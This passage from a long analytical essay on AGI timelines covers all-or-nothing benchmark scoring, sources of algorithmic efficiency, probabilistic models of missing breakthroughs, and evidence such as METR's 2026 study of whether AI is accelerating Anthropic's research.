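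Both results can be true because many tests give credit only for a complete success. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model's chance of getting each step right rises by six percentage points a month:

| Month | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 77% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 83% | 16% |
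| 5 | 89% | 31% |
| 6 | 95% | 60% |

Someone who tests only the whole task sees almost no progress for three months, then a leap from 7% to 60%, while someone who marks each step sees scores rise in a straight line. This shows that a jump doesn't require a sudden discovery. The games in ARC-AGI-3 aren't strings of ten equal steps, though, so the example doesn't prove that steady improvement produced the jump there.

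*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing marking. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement looked gradual. The jump in fully correct answers still matters to someone who needs the exact sum.

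Combining tests also smooths the trend, because different tests jump at different times. An advance that improved everything at once would still show up in the index, though. The clearest candidate for such an advance is o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024, nearly 13 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet from earlier that year. At the old rate of 8 points a year, that is about nineteen months of progress. But the estimated acceleration began five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the estimated date is slightly wrong or something else contributed.

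How sudden progress looks also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the task lengths that METR measures, because this makes their growth roughly a straight line. The same data shoot upwards when plotted in hours. And we can't use a smooth index to foresee changes in an ability it doesn't measure, such as learning a job over several months.

### Where the gains in efficiency come from

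Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Greater use of computing contributed more to performance than better methods did. The smoothness of this trend is partly an assumption, because their main statistical model has efficiency growing at a constant exponential rate. Versions that allowed for other patterns fitted the data almost as well. Even a steady trend could come from a few big ideas or many small ones.

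Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular changes. They removed well-known refinements from a small transformer one at a time, and most turned out to save less than half the computing. The refinements also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. They then extended their results to the scale of 2023's large models:

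| Change | Gain in efficiency | The same gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the doublings. The second came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on making models bigger.

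Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more uneven than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. Their finding supports the argument from sudden discovery better than the index does, but the evidence is fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that their LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and that applying the results to models at least a hundred thousand times larger requires an extreme extrapolation. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the 352 figure.

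Better data may matter as much as better designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using every combination of designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn against concluding that design hardly mattered, because much design work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and a small experiment can't show that benefit.

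Nobody knows the overall rate well. Epoch AI's review found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its author guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high figure, but only for matching a level that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a new model on the output of a better one. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claim that efficiency improves exponentially, and argues that some of the most important changes, including reinforcement learning, aren't really efficiency gains.

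### A discovery outside the large companies

If an idea becomes more valuable as computing power grows, a researcher with little computing power may not recognise its value. Such a researcher would probably have recognised the value of the transformer, which was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in small experiments. They would not have recognised the value of the 2022 correction, because the old and new rules give nearly the same results for small models and differ much only for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A university group that could test such a method only at small scale would have good reason to abandon it.

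*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only as far as the available computing supports it. Suppose a company's algorithms are at level 50 and its computing supports level 100. An idea that would raise the algorithms to 400 takes the company only to 100 until it gets more chips. A group whose computing supports only level 50 gains nothing from the same idea.

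Judging by the history of language models, an outsider would probably need a large company to take up the discovery before it had much effect. But that history may not apply to a very different method. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards, and Byrnes expects the missing method to need about ten data-centre chips. If he is right, an outsider could do most of the work alone.

The same pattern could make a late discovery more sudden. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017 and a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023. If no one had discovered it until 2023, the first company to try it on its largest cluster could have gotten the larger gain at once. But the company would still have had to solve the engineering problems that Patel and Han describe, which took researchers years when they met them one at a time.

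## How much should a possible breakthrough change a forecast?

AI Impacts' latest median date for HLMI is 16 years away. If a forecaster with that median decides that an unforeseen breakthrough adds a 2% chance of HLMI each year, her median moves to about 11 years. If her original forecast already allowed for breakthroughs, her median shouldn't move. Nobody has measured how often researchers make such breakthroughs, so the 2% rate is only an illustration.

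How a possible breakthrough should change a forecast depends on whether AGI requires it. Waiting for a required idea can only make the date later, while a new idea can only make it earlier if present methods would reach AGI anyway. The argument from sudden discovery assumes that an idea is required, but people often use it to argue for earlier dates, as if the idea were a shortcut.

### Waiting for a required idea

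The usual model for events that happen at random but at a steady average rate, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, is a Poisson process. Here it means that a needed idea is as likely to turn up in one month as in any other, and that past discoveries don't affect when the next one comes. If such ideas arrive at a rate of λ per year, the chance of exactly *k* of them in *t* years is

(λ*t*)^*k* × e^(−λ*t*) / *k*!

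where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

If one idea is missing, researchers fail only if they find none, so the chance of success within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the average number of ideas found per year. At one idea per decade, λ is 0.1, and the chance is 39% within five years and 50% within 6.9 years. The average wait is longer, at ten years, because a few very long waits pull it up.

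When three ideas are missing, researchers fail if they find none, one or two, so the chance of success becomes 1 − e^(−λ*t*) × (1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2).

| Ideas missing | Ideas found per decade | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.9 years | 39% | 63% |
| 3 | 1 | 26.7 years | 1.4% | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | 13.4 years | 8% | 32% |

If three ideas are missing instead of one, the median wait is about four times as long, but the five-year chance falls by a factor of 27. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should put the five-year chance at about 20%, almost all of it from the case where only one idea is missing.

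The same formula can test whether a forecast is consistent. Hassabis has said that one or two breakthroughs may be missing, and in January 2026 he gave AGI even odds by the end of the decade. If two were missing, those odds would require about one breakthrough every three years, even if development took no time.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmarks on the way to today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. That is a little under one per decade, but four of the six date from 2010 or later, and the list was made in hindsight. The ideas that AGI still needs could be much rarer, or AI systems that do research could speed them up.

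The formula also assumes that researchers look for the missing ideas one at a time. If three groups each looked for a different idea, at a rate of one per decade per group, the median wait for all three ideas would be 15.8 years instead of 26.7.

### Adding the time to develop it

If engineers need five years to turn the last missing idea into a working system, no future discovery can bring AGI within five years. The chance of AGI within ten years then drops to what the five-year chance was without the delay. With one idea missing, the ten-year chance falls from 63% to 39%. With three missing, it falls from 8% to 1.4%, or from 32% to 8% at the doubled rate. If the delay were fifteen years, as it was for penicillin, an idea that somebody has next month would produce AGI around 2041, and any earlier arrival would have to come from an idea that is already published.

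Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the lag after a breakthrough would be short, because companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers. He also expects them to ignore new approaches as long as language models keep improving, then try the proposals they already have once progress stops. If he is right, a good idea could go untried for years, so the total delay might not be short.

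### Adding a shortcut to a forecast

A shortcut is easier to add to a forecast expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the median wait is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by that rate. A median of 16 years therefore means a hazard rate of about 4.3% a year. If a shortcut adds 2 percentage points, the rate rises to 6.3% and the median wait falls to about 11 years (0.693 ÷ 0.063).

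If the discovery takes five years to develop, only the original 4.3% rate applies during that time, which accounts for 0.217 of the 0.693. The remaining 0.477 takes another 7.5 years at the higher rate, so the median is 12.5 years.

A constant hazard rate is a simplification, but it fits the surveys fairly well. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. With a constant rate and the same median, the chance would reach 25% in 2033.

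The extra 2% is harder to defend. The historical studies of jumps in technology suggested a rate of about 0.1% a year for a typical technology, and one of them included a guess of 0.6% for AI. Even if every such jump produced HLMI immediately, these rates would shorten a 16-year median only to 15.6 or 14.1 years. But a smaller jump could also be enough, so the right figure might be higher.

The effect of the same 2% depends heavily on the original forecast:

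| Original median | With an extra 2% a year | If the discovery also takes five years to develop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 16 years | 11 years | 12.5 years |
| 72 years | 23 years | 27 years |

The last row starts from 2098, the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for full automation of labour. Adding 2 percentage points to the annual chance brings that date forward by half a century, so the argument from sudden discovery looks most powerful against distant dates like this one. But a constant hazard rate with a 72-year median is only about 1% a year, so the addition triples it. The story of penicillin is not nearly enough evidence to justify such a large increase.

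### Counting the same chance twice

AI Impacts defined HLMI by what machines can do, not how they are built, so a respondent who gave a 50% chance by 2042 was supposed to count every route, including discoveries nobody has made yet. If she did, adding another 2% a year for a breakthrough counts that chance twice.

Suppose that 2 of her 4.3 percentage points already accounted for unforeseen breakthroughs. Without those 2 points, her median would have been 30 years instead of 16. If she had allowed for only half of the 2%, she should add the other half, which would move her median to 13 years.

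Nobody knows how much the respondents allowed for breakthroughs. Researchers who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough must have included one, since for them a date for AGI is largely a guess about when somebody will find it. Others may have extended recent progress and left surprises out. Few respondents had thought about the question extensively, so some probably forgot about possible discoveries. But they may equally have forgotten about possible obstacles, and correcting only one of these mistakes would bias the forecast. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2042 can check her number by asking what it would be if she knew that nobody would have an important new idea before then. If the answer is much lower than 50%, she has already included breakthroughs.

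Adding a separate chance of a breakthrough makes more sense when a forecast comes from a model that clearly leaves breakthroughs out. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it took nature to produce human intelligence, and then when developers could afford to train an AI with that much. She assumed that methods would become more efficient along a trend, so her model leaves out discoveries that would suddenly make training a thousand times cheaper.

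In a review of published forecasts from late 2022, Epoch AI gives Cotra's model a median of 2052. Models that rely on broad historical rates and put a lot of probability on very late dates have medians after 2100. Epoch AI thinks those late dates most likely represent futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. So the forecasts that leave the most room for unknown ideas are the later ones, because those ideas are mostly things AGI would have to wait for.

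### Seventy years of failed attempts

The calculations so far take the rate as given. Davidson (2021) tries to estimate the yearly chance of AGI without claiming to know what is missing, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much work went into AI each year and that AGI still didn't exist.

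One traditional answer to such problems is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2) under this rule. If each year counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, which gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten.

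Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/*N*. In his preferred version, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *k* years is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). He chooses *N* = 300, which gives a 4.2% chance (16/379) by 2036.

Davidson bases the 1 in 300 figure on several comparisons. Eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved took a median of 75 years, though he adjusts for the list including only successes. An unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. Very few technologies have transformed work and society, and from their history he derives an upper limit of about 1 in 130 a year. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and would accept anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

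He then tries counting each increase in total research as an attempt, which gives an 8% chance by 2036, and each increase in computing, which gives 15%. Both estimates are higher because research and computing were growing quickly, so the following years would contain many attempts. After averaging the versions and allowing for some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrives at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

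Seventy years without AGI reduce the yearly chance of achieving it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who expected in 1956 that AGI would take a very long time would not be surprised that researchers are still working on it, so their decades of promises are not a good enough reason to dismiss it.

Davidson also tried requiring several independent achievements, which could be breakthroughs. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, one requirement gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, two give 5.4% and a hundred give 6.9%. In the Poisson table, by contrast, more missing ideas made an early arrival much less likely. The results differ because the Poisson calculation fixes how many ideas are missing *today*, while Davidson assumes only that at least one still is. He also holds the chance of AGI within the first hundred years fixed, so extra requirements make success in the 1960s less likely and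 success now more likely.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the approach useless, because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and no sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might take, which doesn't require them to be real. He argues that other ways of doing this would give similar results from the same inputs.

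The more serious problem, which Davidson acknowledges, is that he leaves out all evidence about how close AI is. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term chances too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but now it probably makes them too low. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, the simple version with *N* = 300 gives it a 2.6% chance by 2036, down from 4.2%, because it counts the years that brought ChatGPT and Olympiad gold only as six more years without AGI. Davidson's estimate is still a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about AI's abilities, but anyone reading about AI in 2026 knows something about them. According to the AI Futures Project, he later built a different model, which estimates the computing power AGI would need and includes AI speeding up its own development.

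Scott Alexander applies a similar rule to new ideas on Astral Codex Ten. Under Lindy's law, something that hasn't happened for *T* years has a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of happening in the next *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so an equally revolutionary idea has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. An idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years and a 50% chance within about sixteen. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should put a 25% chance on it arriving in the next three to five years.

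This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. As a forecast, though, it depends too much on when it is made. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the same rule would have given even odds of an equally big idea by 2019. Also, an idea as revolutionary as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs.

### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research group, took the idea of missing discoveries more literally, publishing a list of major technical insights in the history of AI and an interactive model based on them in 2018. The group argues, in a passage quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, that AI advances by accumulating insights, which improve what it can do without using more resources. On this view, more computing power alone would not be enough.

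According to Epoch AI, the model fits a straight line to the number of insights since 1945, counting those at least as significant as the LSTM. The user then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers already have. Suppose they have 100 and find two more each year. If those 100 are 80% of the total, the other 25 will take 12.5 years. If they are half, the rest will take 50 years, and if they are a tenth, 450 years.

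Users who don't want to name one fraction can spread their guess over many with a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. Epoch AI reports that this gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. The median is so late because the distribution leaves a large chance that researchers have found only a small part of what they need.

The main objection to the model is that it assumes insights arrive at a steady rate. They may become rarer once researchers have found the easy ones, or more common as the field grows. When Epoch AI's staff rated how far they trusted five such models, they gave this one a weight of only 0.03 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for Davidson's and 0.50 for Cotra's.

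Progress since 2018 has exposed another weakness in the model. Language models improved enormously after the transformer, but more through greater use of computing than through better methods. Insights also differ hugely in importance. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains in efficiency to two changes, so counting every insight above some threshold equally is a poor way to measure how far away human-level AI is. The model is still useful for someone who is sure that scaling has nearly run out, because they have to say what fraction of the ideas they think is missing.

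### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, get a much lower number by listing everything that has to go right. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, when Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. By transformative AGI they mean AI that does nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They give each of ten steps a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed:

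| Kind of step | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Algorithms for AGI 60%; a way for it to learn faster than people 40% | 24% |
| Cost and manufacturing | Running costs below $25 an hour 16%; cheap, capable robots 60%; enough chips and electricity 46% | 4.4% |
| No derailment | By regulation 70%; by delays that AI causes 90%; by war 70%; by pandemics 90%; by depressions 95% | 38% |

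Together these come to 0.4%. Most of the pessimism comes from cost and manufacturing. The essay gives the missing ideas a 24% chance of arriving by 2043, which is about 1.4% a year over twenty years. Someone who wants to know when AGI will first exist in a laboratory, regardless of cost, can't use the 0.4% figure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low result. If every step had an 80% chance, the total would be 11%, and a total of 50% would require over 93% for each step. The method could still be right, since AGI might really need ten uncertain things. But the estimate will be too low if there are other routes around a step, or if the forecaster underestimates how much success at one step helps with the next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided both mistakes, and they did adjust for some connections between steps, such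 as faster construction of chip factories once AGI is in sight.

Their treatment of derailments is less convincing. A war in 2038 can't prevent AGI that companies deployed in 2033, so the danger of derailment should be much smaller if the ideas come early. They also doubted that AI would greatly speed up improvements in computer hardware, which is one way success at the first steps could make the later ones easier.

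The 16% estimate for running costs now looks low for the office-work part of the paper's definition of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and allow that AGI might need up to ten thousand times more or fewer. A current data-centre chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵, so matching their figure for the brain would take at least 100,000 chips. Language models that write software and prove theorems run on far fewer, though this doesn't prove that a complete AGI would be equally cheap to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's doubts about robots and about learning have held up better, because AI still can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does.

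## Could AI systems make the missing discoveries themselves?

AI could speed up the search for a missing idea by doing some of the research. It already seems to have sped up research at Anthropic, and it has helped solve famous problems in mathematics. But people still direct the work, and the evidence that AI speeds up the improvement of existing methods is much stronger than the evidence that it produces the new ideas AGI may need.

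### A faster search

If AI systems can write the code for an experiment, run it and read the results, a company can try more ideas each month. Nobody could predict which idea would work, but discoveries should come more often, and if they came twice as often, the expected wait for the next one would halve. This resembles the later work on penicillin at Peoria, where researchers looked for moulds that made more of the drug. The more moulds they tried, the sooner they could expect to find a good one. The argument differs from the one based on Fleming's original discovery, which needed a particular spore to land on his plate during an unusually cool spell. He couldn't have made that more likely by working harder.

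In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI speeds up the research needed to build the next. Generations arrive faster and faster only if that speed-up outpaces the growth in the amount of research needed. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to build, and each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the next two take 9 months and then just under 7. If each makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next two take 15 months and then almost 19. AI speeds up research in both cases, but only the first leads to runaway progress, so a company could measure a real speed-up from AI without being close to runaway progress.

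### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of such a speed-up comes from METR's study, published on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing used for training, records of how efficient Anthropic's methods had become, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

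The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest models, was about 1.7.

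METR's overall estimate, a doubling with a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project agreed with it. The estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only "well-specified tasks", such as a programming problem with a right answer. METR is less sure how much faster AI is improving at broader, vaguer work.

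METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. But the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

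Rodriguez points out in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that AI caused the acceleration, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. A new method or a round of hiring might have started the acceleration, and AI might have kept it going.

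AI contributed mostly by helping people. METR heard of early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training, but no major discoveries. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to Anthropic, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. These findings are compatible if that quarter is mainly routine work.

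METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms. It found no evidence of a serious obstacle, but it isn't confident that there are none, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more information.

### Disputes about the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same test scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Ord calculates that, after accounting for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Todd had raised a similar possibility earlier in 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

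METR's finding about training computing doesn't completely answer Ord's argument. A company can increase its computing at the same average rate as before but in fewer, larger steps, and its scores will then seem to rise faster just after a large step. The models Anthropic trained after Mythos are a better answer, because they make a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

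The confidence interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Another problem is the period METR used for comparison. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, catching up with its rivals would look like an acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up is smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Naam is less convinced. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he thinks much of the publicly visible improvement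 was catching up, and cites Imas and Garicano, who find that Anthropic's faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

A new method can also speed up AI progress even if AI does none of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI had been improving faster on three of four measures, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models.

### The redacted evidence

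Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. McCandlish said Anthropic withheld it because details of what makes the research faster are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, which would make the dangers worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the people who had seen it were unsure how to combine it.

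Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when the study appeared. But its public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. It has set a warning line at the point where its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it wrote in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

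METR concluded that the public document understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the line. Later in November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the line.

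METR has also criticised Anthropic. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it agreed that the danger from automated research was very low but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

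A separate arrangement may provide better evidence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and broad access to its internal systems. They can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

### Why faster work may not mean faster discovery

Anthropic's staff report a much bigger effect than METR does. In informal polls answered with emoji, their average estimate in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. It had already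 warned in its May review that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

Anthropic's contributors also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

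Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tries to work out how writing eight times as much code affects research output. If each new line is as useful and concise as the old ones, coding tools alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Other people at METR disagree, and Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

A simple example shows why so much extra code is informative. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each finding needs fixed amounts of both. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, so they would produce twice as many findings and need only twice as much code. If they actually write eight times as much, either the extra code replaces other work, as when a researcher runs an experiment instead of spending a day deciding whether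 it is worth running, or much of it isn't very useful. Kwa's assumption rules out the second explanation, and this is the weakest part of his argument.

One commenter on Kwa's argument described a case where the extra code doesn't help much. AI let them test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but they found good ones about as often as before.

The obvious test would be to have the same researchers work with and without AI and compare the results. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an experiment would be hard to organise but extremely informative.

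### How long AI can work alone

To make discoveries without much help, AI needs to work reliably for long periods. Naam's figures come from real tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for failures that might have had other causes, such as unclear instructions or broken tools.

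The times forecast from test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap is expected, because METR times its test tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the particular project might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold difference.

Suppose an AI makes mistakes at a steady rate and can't recover from them. If it completes 80% of 16-minute tasks, it will complete about 19% of two-hour tasks and about 1 in 800 eight-hour tasks. Real systems recover from some mistakes, so these figures are too low, but nobody could leave such a system to work alone for the months that a hard research problem takes.

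Naam's figures are compatible with METR's if people give AI many short tasks and check the results, but they make it less likely that AI will soon replace those people. METR agrees that the tests have become a problem. The post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

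A more direct test is to give an AI a whole research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. The agents therefore failed at the part of the work that matters most for a breakthrough, though two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and Anthropic has since released better models than the one mainly used in the study.

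### Computing power for experiments

If a company uses AI to come up with ten times as many experiments but has the same number of chips, it can either run each experiment with a tenth of the computing or test only the best proposals. Either way, it won't get ten times as many results.

METR found that experiments probably won't run short of computing in the coming year, which is evidence against this limit, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. There are also good reasons to think the limit is flexible. Companies keep buying chips, and AI can help write software that gets more out of each one. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models first, and such tests would have been enough to spot the transformer.

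But a small test would probably have missed the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. If small tests would also miss the method that AGI needs, a company would have to test ideas on large models, and AI would speed up the search much less. If the method instead needs only about ten chips, as Byrnes expects, a large company could run thousands of full-sized experiments at once, and computing power would hardly limit the search.

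### Judgement about what to try

Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. Now they try far more. One said they had found very promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude".

How much this helps depends on how good the extra ideas are. Suppose a team used to test its best five ideas each month and one in fifty worked, so it found something useful about every ten months. If it now tests fifty a month and the extra ideas are just as good, it will find something useful about every month. But if the extra ideas are ones it would once have rejected, and only one in 500 of those works, it will find something about every five months, which is about twice as many discoveries from ten times as many tests.

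Better judgement and more computing power can partly replace each other, because the better a team is at choosing ideas, the fewer experiments it has to run. AI may therefore contribute a lot before it has anything like a top researcher's judgement, provided that each experiment needs little computing power. When experiments need a lot, someone still has to choose well, because a company can't run hundreds of its largest training runs to see which idea works.

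AI's judgement could improve too, because developers could train models on records of past experiments to predict the results of new ones. This should work best for small changes to familiar methods, which have many past examples. Radically new ideas are rare, and because most unusual proposals fail, a model trained on past results might learn to reject even the good ones, as experienced researchers can.

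### Has AI had ideas of the right kind?

Mathematics is the field where AI has come closest to original discovery. Rodriguez mentions a problem that AI helped settle after 87 years, and in November AI systems reportedly helped produce the machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), with 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

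These results suggest that test scores can miss important progress. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI is now helping to solve such problems.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check thousands of attempted proofs without anyone judging them. Some of AI's missing abilities would be fairly easy to test in a similar way. To test a method for continual learning, for instance, a researcher could train a small model on something new and check whether it retains what it learned before. Testing whether an AI can learn a job over six months would be much harder, because it takes either six months or a simulation, which might leave out the unwritten rules and difficult clients that make the job hard to learn.

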